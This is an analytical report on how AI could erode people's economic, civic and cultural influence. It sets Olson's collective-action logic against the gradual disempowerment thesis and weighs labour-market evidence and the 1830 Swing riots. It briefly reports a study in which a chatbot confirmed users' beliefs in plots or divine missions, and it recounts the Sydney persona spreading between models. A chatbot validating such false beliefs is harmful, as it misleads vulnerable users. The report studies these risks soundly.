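# Concentrated and diffuse losses of human influence to AI, and whether organised losers can win protection for everyone

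## Concentrated losses, diffuse losses and human influence

Artificial intelligence (AI) takes something from a translator who loses most of an income to machine translation, and also from a citizen whose government needs citizens' work and taxes a little less each year. The translator can identify the loss, because commissions stop coming, rates drop and colleagues describe the same thing. In a survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43% said it had lowered their income, according to The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024). These figures are self-reported, but employment data are consistent with them. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) compared local labour markets in the United States after Google launched its translation app, and found that translator employment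 fell in areas that used the app more.

The citizen has no such story, because the citizen's loss is so far mostly a forecast. Pay arrives, the schools are open, and elections take place on schedule. Public accounts also don't yet show the state relying less on working people. Taxes on labour, including social contributions, made up 51.5% of all EU tax revenue in 2024, up from 51.1% the year before (European Commission, 2026).

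The translator has suffered a concentrated loss, which falls heavily on each member of a group small or distinct enough to recognise itself. The citizen has suffered a diffuse loss, which is spread so thinly over a population that few people notice it or would act on it alone. Political scientists have long sorted policies in a similar way. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, discusses James Q. Wilson's version, which classifies policy changes by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or dispersed. The definition of a concentrated loss includes recognition because people can lose heavily and still not know who else is losing. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, shows that current models disagree widely about which occupations AI threatens, and suggests that this may be why public opinion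 on AI remains unsettled.

### Why small groups organise and large ones seldom do

The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who points out in *collective action* (Olson, 2008) that whatever a group wins together goes to every member, including those who did nothing to win it. A person who lobbies alone for a group of ten bears the whole cost and receives a tenth of the benefit. In a group of a million, the share is a millionth, and one person's absence makes no noticeable difference. Small groups can also bargain, since each member sees whether the others do their part. Large groups that do organise usually rely on what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. For example, a union makes membership a condition of the job, or a medical association offers its members insurance and referrals. Consumers,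 taxpayers and the unemployed have few such incentives, and most of them belong to no organisation that acts for their common interest.

A group's size does not by itself prevent it from acting. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) showed that Olson's arithmetic holds only when the cost of winning rises with the number of people who benefit. Lobbying for a law can cost much the same whether it covers a thousand people or fifty million. Suppose that one person in a hundred has both the interest and the means to pay for the whole campaign. A group of n people then contains at least one such person with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of ten, a little over 60% for a hundred, and near certainty for a thousand. The reasoning fails where the campaign costs more than anyone in the group would pay, which Oliver and Marwell admit is common.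 On this view, diffuse losses go unopposed because none of the people affected has a large enough stake to act. Translators could act on everyone else's behalf, provided that the protection they want also covers everyone else.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from January 2025, gives the fullest account of what citizens stand to lose. A version, *Position* (2025), appeared at a machine-learning conference that July. Earlier work on AI catastrophe mostly concerned deliberate misuse or a sudden takeover by systems with aims of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that ordinary people could lose human influence, their ability to affect what the economy, culture and the state produce, without any hostile machine or single leap in capability.

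The argument starts from the observation that large institutions serve people tolerably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points to a larger, richer and longer-lived population despite wars and pollution. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of human influence. People use explicit influence on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott or petition. They also have implicit influence, even if they do nothing political, because institutions need their work, taxes, service or cooperation. The researchers suspect that implicit influence matters more. It is also harder to see, because nobody has ever lived without it.

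Leverage, the harm a group can do by withholding something others need, connects the two. A strike is explicit influence, but it works only because the employer needs the labour. A 2026 forum post, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, argues that democracy also rested on leverage. Industrialisation gathered workers in cities where they could organise, states came to depend on broad tax bases and mass armies, and citizens gained many ways to do harm by refusing to cooperate. The post acknowledges that scholars don't agree on which of these developments caused democracy, so the history suggests this mechanism but doesn't prove it.

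AI enters at the next step. If machines can do the work, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken together.

People currently account for most of the economy's demand and supply. Consumer spending is about 70% of US gross domestic product, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms make things people want because people have money to spend, which most of them have because firms employ them. A company that replaces staff with AI saves on wages, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. In the paper's sketch, wages rise for a while before they collapse. Once AI does most of the work of production, strikes stop very little, disreputable industries no longer have trouble hiring, and households direct a shrinking share of spending.

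Culture is a less familiar case. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices and art as things that spread from person to person, so a practice that ruined its followers tended to vanish with them. This put a weak limit on harmful culture. AI systems can now write, recommend and reply, and what spreads among them need not benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in later training data. Models from other companies then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the example matters to their argument because the pattern persisted through being easy for machines to reproduce.

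States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they need most of the rest to comply without force. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that much of the pressure to extend schooling and political rights came from this need. A police force can also refuse an order. A government that uses AI for surveillance, policing and administration needs the consent of far fewer people. If it is also funded by taxes on AI profits, it comes to resemble a rentier state, which gets its revenue from a source such as oil instead of from its citizens.

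*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect public budgets in the EU. Governments there tax labour income at about 37% and capital income at 19.6%, so when a machine takes over a worker's task, income shifts to capital and is taxed less. In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 in public services. Output grows by 12%, but tax receipts grow by less. If public services keep pace with demand and tax rates don't change, the budget deficit rises by nearly 1% of value added. A government that loses revenue when income shifts away from workers still has a strong reason to care what they earn, and it would become independent of them only once it could fund itself by taxing capital.

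Kulveit and colleagues add that where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, as when media companies profit from compulsive viewing, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff would. Losses of human influence in one domain also spread to the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend the money on lobbying and media, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so obtain laws and attitudes that favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state cannot be counted on to regulate firms, or public opinion to restrain the state, because the domains can influence each other harmfully as easily as helpfully. Relying on the state to repair the economy may only shift the burden to a state that itself depends less and less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this process ends with people unable to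 command resources or affect outcomes, and they think extinction is possible.

### Rising income, falling influence

Much of this could happen while people get richer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for an outcome in which people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but steadily lose influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The model by Bastani and colleagues covers budgets and doesn't measure influence, but it shows how easily wealth and influence can diverge. In the main scenario, its equations imply that wages rise by about 3% while labour's share of value added falls from 52% to about 47%. The average worker is better off, but workers together contribute a smaller share of what the economy produces. The wage gain depends on capital flowing in freely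 from abroad; with a fixed capital stock, wages fall.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the loss of cultural influence to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and wider distribution than before, but Indigenous cultures remain marginal in the states where these peoples live. The political equivalent might be a country with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, where elections are still held but the winners mostly approve what AI advisers have drafted.

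A loss like this is diffuse almost by definition. One citizen of a country of fifty million has so little influence over it that he or she would not notice losing half. No single event marks the loss, and nobody is obviously to blame, because each firm or ministry that adopts AI takes a small and usually sensible step, and, as 80,000 Hours observes, the first to adopt it succeed. People who profit from AI in other ways also lose influence, but they have little reason to complain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush emergency relief to sectors that visibly collapse but neglect the slow decline of people's part in the economy. This is not a finding, but it is what one would expect from Olson's logic.

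Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives and history. They do not measure any fall in influence, and they list such measurement as future work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual accounts add social domains to a technological story but leave them underdeveloped. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are, and mentions that advanced AI might itself help people solve the problem.

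The argument seems weakest where it infers that a state will respond less to people if it depends less on them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. But those governments still depend on everyone else's work, so the example cannot show how much influence votes would give people in a state that needed nobody's work.

### Narrow and general protection, income and influence

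Groups with concentrated losses do organise, and they sometimes win protection. Narrow protection is a rule, contract or payment that benefits only the group that won it, such as a fee that AI developers pay translators for the use of their past work. General protection is a rule that also covers people outside the group. For example, translators might win a law requiring a person to check every machine translation of medical instructions, which would also benefit patients.

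It also matters what a remedy gives back. Money can replace a translator's lost earnings in full, but it does not replace leverage, because a person who lives on a monthly payment has no labour to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues list universal basic income among the ways people might share in growth even as their part in economic decisions shrinks. A restoration of influence, by contrast, gives people back a say or leverage. A remedy can be narrow or general in either respect, as some invented examples show:

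| | Protects income | Protects influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A severance fund for translators whom one publisher replaces with AI | A union's right to veto the use of AI at that publisher |
| **General** | A yearly payment to every resident out of taxes on AI profits | A right for citizens to force a public vote on how their government uses AI |

The translators' demand for payment from AI developers, reported by The Next Web, belongs in the top left. Oliver and Marwell give some reason to hope for the bottom row, since a group that lobbies for a rule usually loses nothing when the rule covers other people too. But the group does lose if it has to share a fixed fund, because each claimant gets less as the number of claimants grows. A group that wants such a fund therefore has a strong reason to limit who can claim. When the hardest hit organise, will what they win cover the others,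 and will it restore influence as well as income?

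## Which AI losses are concentrated and which are diffuse

Four tests help to classify a loss: how much each person loses, whether those affected can recognise one another, whether they can trace the loss to AI, and whether they already belong to an organisation that could act for them. The first two come from the definition of a concentrated loss. The other two affect how people respond to a loss. For example, people who blame the economy for their bad luck have nobody in particular to resist.

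Suppose AI costs a country $3 billion a year. If 100,000 people bear the cost, each loses $30,000, which for many would be most of a salary. If 100 million people bear it, each loses $30. A $10 million campaign would need $100 from each person in the smaller group, far less than each could recover. It would need only ten cents from each person in the larger group, but collecting the money would cost more than it raised, and hardly anyone would give up an evening to save $30.

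Colleagues in one department or residents of one town recognise each other at once, but customers who each get slightly worse answers from a helpline do not. Tracing a loss depends on what people believe as well as on what caused it. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the political response to layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whom the public holds responsible. An employer that blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway therefore gives its staff a target, and the technology site Gizmodo reports that some companies now face accusations of using AI as a scapegoat. Organising is easier for people who already have a union, because it has a membership list, some money and staff who know how to bargain. People can found a union after a loss, but many of them will have left the trade by the time it is running.

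The table applies the tests to the main losses. The entries are judgements, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

| Loss | Size per head | Recognise one another? | Trace it to AI? | Existing organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators losing commissions | Large | Yes | Usually | Yes, with little power over clients |
| Office staff whose employer automates | Large for those dismissed | Yes | If the employer gives AI as the reason | Sometimes |
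| Young people never hired | Large | Hardly | Rarely | No |
| A city that lives on outsourced office work | Large for workers, modest for neighbours | Yes | Partly | Local government and business groups |
| Citizens' leverage over the state | Small so far | No | No | None for this purpose |
| People's influence over culture | Small so far | No | Rarely | Only among those who make culture for a living |

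### Occupations and young workers

Economists call an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not anyone yet uses it for them. The best current data on exposed occupations do not show a large group losing its work all at once. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026, updated in August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month using records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

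Separating workers by age changes the result. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly moved. The decline comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks for them than to help them do the tasks themselves.

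In France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than elsewhere since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the Banque de France's figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet employment at firms that report using AI intensively has changed little relative to other firms, because fewer people are leaving jobs too. If a firm of 1,000 used to hire 100 people a year and lose 100, and now hires 70 and loses 70, its headcount stays the same, but 30 applicants a year miss out on a job there.

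Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026, when it saw little sign that AI was the reason young Canadians find it harder to get work, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). An earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), lists other possible causes, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

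The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. The American figure is a gap between two groups of young workers, and it is wide partly because the less exposed group did well. The French figure counts permanent hires. Mehdi and Frenette found that Canadian employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, but the American data also show growth until Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate workers by age. The American sample also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and it overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap is smaller in national surveys and shrinks when they control for education, and that exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. They present the figures as descriptive and do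 not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

Results can differ even within one country. Researchers at the Bank of Canada compared how readily the workers most and least exposed to AI find jobs. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, the gap was 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 13.9 points in 2025, while the rate at which people lost or left jobs barely differed. The researchers warn against treating AI as the only cause.

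The evidence is fairly consistent that where AI is affecting employment, it does so mostly by making it harder for newcomers to get hired. An Irish government report came to the same view, according to Gizmodo, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, points to similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. This weakens the case for expecting workers to organise against AI, because those who already have jobs, colleagues and union membership are mostly keeping them so far.

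Some occupations still stand out. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming had turned down in both France and the United States while the value of the sector's output kept rising, so the fall in jobs isn't simply due to a lack of business. Programmers are well placed to recognise one another and to see what AI does to their work. Clerical staff are in a weaker position. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*, reports that economists at HEC Paris and the Banque de France count about 4.5 million French employees in the most exposed jobs, with accounting, administrative and secretarial staff at the top. Nearly 63% are women, compared with 49.5% of all employees. The 4.5 million figure measures what AI could do, not how many people have lost anything. If the losses come, they will be spread across a great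 many employers, and a group that large faces the difficulty that Olson described.

### Creative trades and outsourcing cities

Creative workers pass the recognition test more easily than most. They share agents, publishers, credits and professional bodies, and they can often see machine-made work where their own used to appear. There is less evidence of what they have lost than the public debate suggests. The Society of Authors' survey of translators still provides the clearest income figures, but members with the most to complain about may be more likely to answer a union survey.

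Official statistics have so far mostly measured exposure. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026), at Statistics Canada and the department of Canadian Heritage, examined Canada's cultural industries and cautioned that older trends and other economic forces might explain what looks like an effect of AI. They also note that generative AI has made it easier to produce new music, video, images and text. An illustrator therefore competes with both AI and amateurs who use it, and may never learn which of them took a commission. This weakens the tracing test for individual freelancers, though falling rates across a whole trade are easier to recognise.

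Screenwriters, illustrators and translators face equally concentrated losses to AI, but screenwriters have more leverage, mainly because of whom they work for. They sell to a small number of studios and have a union that can stop production, which it did in 2023 with AI among the issues. Illustrators and translators sell to thousands of clients who will not notice if one supplier refuses a job.

Losses can also be concentrated in a place. Parts of Manila, Cebu and Bengaluru depend on call centres and back offices that serve companies abroad. The American, French and Canadian studies provide little direct evidence about these cities, and this report has no reliable count of the jobs AI has removed there, but the indirect evidence is worrying. Customer service is one of SIEPR's two examples of occupations where young workers have lost ground while older ones held steady. Journal du Net's *Les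 salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring for French office jobs to remote work, on the grounds that jobs that are easier to do from home are also easier to automate. Offshore office work is remote by definition. Remoteness can't be the whole explanation, though, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after controlling for it.

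Suppose that in a city of one million, 20,000 call-centre workers earning $6,000 a year lose their jobs. The city loses $120 million in wages. If the workers used to spend half of that locally, their landlords, shopkeepers and bus drivers lose $60 million in sales, or $60 for each resident. The loss is heavy for the workers and light for most of their neighbours, but everybody can see the empty offices, and the city already has a mayor and a chamber of commerce, so it can organise more easily than many occupations can. But it lacks leverage, because the companies that decided to automate have their headquarters, regulators and voters elsewhere. Towns do much better when they oppose projects that need their land, as with local votes against data centres.

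### What anyone has measured about civic and cultural loss

Citizens' leverage over the state fails all four tests at present. The closest measure is labour's share of tax revenue, which in the EU had not begun to fall by 2024. Some argue that AI affects policy responsiveness (how far governments do what most citizens want), but no one has measured an effect. To do so, a researcher would have to track how often policy follows majority opinion over years in which the state came to rely less on people's work, and rule out other causes of any change.

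More is known about what AI does to individuals. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They asked how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human rater's.

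Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common serious problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases, the chatbot typically confirmed a user's belief in a plot or a divine mission. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for software development. These figures count conversations that could do harm. Evidence that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence of distorted actions, such as sending a message the AI had written and regretting it, appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never return to mention it.

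At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations. The people in them are strangers to each other, and many do not feel they have lost anything. Users gave a thumbs-up to the problematic conversations more often than to the average one. In a separate set of conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the reasons are unclear.

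None of this measures human influence in the sense that matters for democracy, because a person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values in a country that ignores them. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, though it is still a conjecture. Teams of people and AI systems may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI has distorted the judgement of the people in those teams, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody holds.

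Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that cultural loss is harder to notice than unemployment, because people whose tastes have shifted under the influence of AI simply want different things and will not feel robbed. Sahoo describes AI displacing people as makers of culture, as the editors and curators who choose what spreads, and as the friends, teachers and opponents who help others work out what they think. Sahoo also expects AI to make culture more uniform, because its training data favour some languages and groups over others.

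To detect such changes, Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture in each country or region:

C = wₚπₚ + wₛπₛ + wᵣπᵣ + w_dπ_d

Here πₚ is the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, πₛ is the share of distribution decisions made by people, πᵣ measures how much cultural exchange happens between people rather than with machines, and π_d is the diversity of AI output compared with human output. The weights w add up to 1. With equal weights and scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, the index is 0.625.

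The design is sensible in some ways. The production score counts works by the attention they receive, so a million generated songs that nobody plays would hardly affect it. Sahoo would also require a review whenever any score fell too quickly, so that a gain in diversity could not hide a loss of human control over distribution. But each jurisdiction would choose its own weights, which would make totals hard to compare between countries, and the index is a proposal rather than a dataset. Even a figure for AI's share of new songs or articles would be only part of the answer, because it would not show who chose what people saw or heard.

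Sahoo's claim that the loss hides itself is also hard to test, because we would expect public silence whether AI had captured people's tastes or nothing much had happened. The claim is probably too strong as well. Artists, teachers and parents already object loudly to AI in culture, so at least some people can see a change while it is under way.

### Losses that fit neither category

Young people who never get a first job lose wages and the experience that would have qualified them for the next one. Yet no firm has dismissed them, and rejection emails seldom give a reason. The 75,000 young people a year in France who would otherwise have had a permanent contract are known only as a difference between two statistics. Nobody could identify them even with perfect records, because no one knows which applicants the firms would have chosen.

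Young people who haven't found a first job could in principle find each other through universities or online, but unions exist to serve people who already have jobs. When an employer wants a smaller workforce, a union can accept a hiring freeze in return for a promise of no dismissals, which will satisfy everyone in the negotiation. Hiring and departures have both fallen in France, which is consistent with such bargains but doesn't show that unions made any. The number of young people without a first job can also grow for other reasons. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reports that 26% of Canadians aged 15 to 24 have never had a job, up from 21% three years earlier, and does not attribute the rise to AI.

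This loss is too heavy to count as diffuse, but the people who bear it are too hard to identify for it to count as concentrated. It may be the least likely of these losses to have a defender, since even citizens in general have political parties competing for their votes.

The same event can cause a concentrated loss for some people and a diffuse loss for others. Suppose a local paper with 30 staff and 60,000 readers closes because readers now get AI summaries of its stories and advertisers have left. The staff's loss is concentrated by every test. Each reader loses a little: a report on the council's budget that they might have skipped anyway, and the chance that a reporter would have caught a problem. The readers' loss is partly civic, because a council that nobody watches has less reason to care what residents think. Severance pay would compensate the staff but not the readers, whereas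 a deal that kept three reporters covering the council would help both.

### Would people really stand by?

Sorting losses in this way can make the public seem passive, and *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that it is. Its main objection is that in *Gradual Disempowerment*, automation weakens people and their weakness permits more automation, but no strike, law or change in public mood ever slows the process. History suggests that people would push back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already fought over AI, and the people it now threatens are often skilled professionals who know how to organise. Countries also differ, so a process that runs unchecked in one may meet strong labour protections in another.

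The critique also points out that people act on what they expect, whether or not they are right, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Citizens who expected AI to take away their leverage could therefore use that leverage while they still had it. If enough of them did, the diffuse loss would provoke resistance before it happened.

Kulveit and colleagues had already considered a simpler version of this objection in 2025. They accept that people might notice what was happening, but doubt that this would be enough to overcome lobbying and media funded by the profits from automation. That explains why resistance might fail, but not why the scenario contains so little of it, and the critique seems right on this point.

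A better reply uses the four tests, by which textile workers, farm labourers and screenwriters all had concentrated losses. Their resistance is good evidence that societies react when people can see a loss, name it and find others who share it, but much weaker evidence that anyone will react to a slow decline in how much the state needs its citizens. The critique mentions people who act on behalf of everyone, such as hunger strikers and activists who try to corrupt training data. But by its own account, current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

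A weakness of this reply is that it treats the fights of weavers and screenwriters as if they concerned only those workers. If such fights regularly end in rules that cover everybody, people with diffuse losses may not need to notice their losses to be protected.

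## The view that workers' fights end up protecting everyone

People who take this view accept that hardly anyone will campaign over a diffuse loss, but they think this matters less than it seems. A group that stands to lose its livelihood has good reason to pay for organisers, lawyers and strike funds, and it often cannot limit the benefits to its own members. Suppose that call-centre staff who want to save their jobs persuade a legislature to give every caller the right to speak to a person. Millions of callers would benefit from a campaign they had never heard of. They would be free riders in Olson's sense, but this would do little harm because the staff would have paid for the whole campaign.

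Workers' gains can reach outsiders in several ways. Some gains, such as clean air in a factory, can't be given to some people there and withheld from others. Others spread because legislators would rather write one rule for everybody than defend a favour to one trade. A fight may set a precedent that other groups can use. It may also frighten a government into changing who has a say, which affects every later decision. This last effect would matter most for human influence, and economists have studied it closely in a rural uprising in England.

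### The Swing riots

In 1830 most farm labourers in southern and eastern England owned no land and lived on wages. They earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, beating grain with a hand-held flail to loosen it from the husks. One worker could do the job of five with a horse-powered threshing machine, and the job of ten with a water-powered one. From August 1830, labourers in Kent and then across much of the country smashed the machines, burned barns and haystacks, and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. Farmers received threatening letters signed by a fictional "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 incidents by 1832.

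The labourers' loss was concentrated. They worked side by side and could see the machine that was replacing them. They had no union, but other ties helped them act together. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks rather than the mass media, and that local organisers helped the riots spread.

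Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest, so it is unclear how much of it the machines caused. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) mapped threshing machines by parish, the smallest unit of local government, using farming surveys and a search of advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

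That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, which is something that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers tended not to sow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when machines were rarer, soil had no clear connection with unrest.

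This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The soil method implies more than six extra riots per machine, even though the average parish had only 0.3 riots. A simple regression implies about 0.35 per machine. One reason for the gap is that the records miss most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement that mentioned one. Caprettini and Voth also found that each machine was associated with about a third as many extra riots in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily leave for other work.

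### From the riots to the Reform Act

At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830. Apart from London and Liverpool, the big industrial cities had no members of Parliament (MPs) of their own, while landowners controlled the seats of many small towns. The Whigs, a loose party that favoured limited reform, took office that November. Their reform bill passed its first important vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became in effect a referendum on reform.

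Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, asked whether the riots influenced that election. They compared the number of riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of seats that pro-reform candidates won, allowing for earlier results and for differences in population, economy and control by landowners. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the pro-reform share. The average constituency had about 9.5 riots nearby, which implies a rise of about 4.5 points, or a third of the actual rise from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the rise to the riots, and their other methods give effects two to five times as large.

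Two checks support their reading. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no measurable difference, and the places that later had riots had not voted differently in 1830. The labourers couldn't vote, and many of those who could were the farmers and landowners they threatened. Aidt and Franck suggest that these voters backed a limited reform to prevent an alliance between radical politicians and the poor.

The reformers won the election, but the House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832, riots followed in the industrial towns, and the king promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill. The Reform Act became law in June. It moved seats to the industrial cities and the counties and increased the electorate to between 4% and 6% of the population.

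Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, re-analysed the data and rejected the claim that the riots played an important part in passing the Act. Aidt and Franck had used travelling time from Sevenoaks, the village in Kent where the riots began, as an instrument, and had assumed that every extra riot had the same effect. Saiegh argues that their largest estimates result from that assumption. Saiegh's online appendix shows that the instrumental estimate becomes too imprecise to rule out zero once the calculation allows for constituencies in the same county being similar.

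Saiegh then estimates that the riots may have given the reformers between 23 and 30 seats, or 46 if riots up to 50 km away are included. Each seat that changes sides alters a majority by two votes, and the government won votes on reform by an average of 96.5. Without the riots, that average would have been 46 to 60 votes lower, or 92 lower on the wider count. Saiegh concludes that the bill would have passed anyway. This is convincing for the narrower count, but on the wider one the average majority falls to 4.5, and the government would probably have lost some of the votes on reform.

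Saiegh also doubts that fear was the motive. If voters were reacting to violence they had seen, riots should have had less effect in towns where many voters lived elsewhere. The estimates show no significant difference, but they are too imprecise to settle the question.

The MPs who had given the bill its majority of one seem to have paid little attention to the labourers. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found that violence in towns had some influence on how MPs voted in March 1831, but violence in the countryside had none. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and some MPs expected to gain from the new distribution of seats. The Swing riots probably won the reformers some seats at the election, but nobody has shown that reform depended on the riots.

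Evidence from other countries gives the general idea more support. According to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% increase in the odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. For a country with a 10% chance of reform, this would mean a chance of about 16%.

The labourers themselves fared badly. The authorities put 1,976 people on trial, jailed 644, transported 505 to Australia and executed 19, according to Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing letter to Mr Biddle, farmer, High Wycombe*. The protests continued for a time after these sentences. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, found nearly eleven times as many arson attacks in the south-east during the following year as earlier historians had counted, but by late 1833 only scattered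 incidents remained.

The Reform Act gave farm labourers no vote. Two years later the new Parliament passed the Poor Law Amendment Act, which took away much of the relief they had rioted to improve. Able-bodied people could no longer get financial support outside a workhouse, according to UK Parliament. The commissioners whose work led to this law had investigated the riots, according to The Peel Web's *Report of the Poor Law Commissioners on the agricultural disturbances of 1830*. Aidt and Franck report that the commissioners blamed low wages and unemployment for 300 of the 410 cases they examined. The labourers' most lasting practical gain was probably the spread of allotments, small plots on which they could grow food. They had no union of their own until 1872, and most of those who headed households did not get the vote until 1884.

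If the riots helped to pass the Reform Act, the protection went to a different group from the people who had the concentrated loss and took the risks.

### Why a vote can be worth more than money

A frightened government can usually offer money, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why money may not be enough. People who can threaten a government this year may be unable to do so next year, and they know that the payments will probably stop when the threat does. A vote lets them keep taxing the rich after the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore describe extending the franchise as a commitment to future payments.

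In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can sometimes revolt. An opportunity to revolt arises in any given year with probability q. When it does, the rich pay each poor person T, the most they can afford, and in quiet years they pay nothing. Suppose the poor value a pound next year at β times a pound today. During a year of unrest, the promise of money is then worth

T + βqT / (1 − β)

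to each of them. With the vote, the poor can take T every year, which is worth

T / (1 − β).

If T is £10 and β is 0.9, the vote is worth £100. The promise is worth £19 if opportunities to revolt come one year in ten, and £82 if they come eight years in ten. If each poor person expects a revolution to be worth £50, the rich can prevent one with money where these opportunities are frequent, but have to offer the vote where they are rare.

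Surprisingly, a group that poses a constant threat is more likely to get money than power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France gave more people the vote. A modern union that can strike every year is in a similar position. Its members can trust an employer's payments to continue, so they have less reason to hold out for a say in how the employer uses AI.

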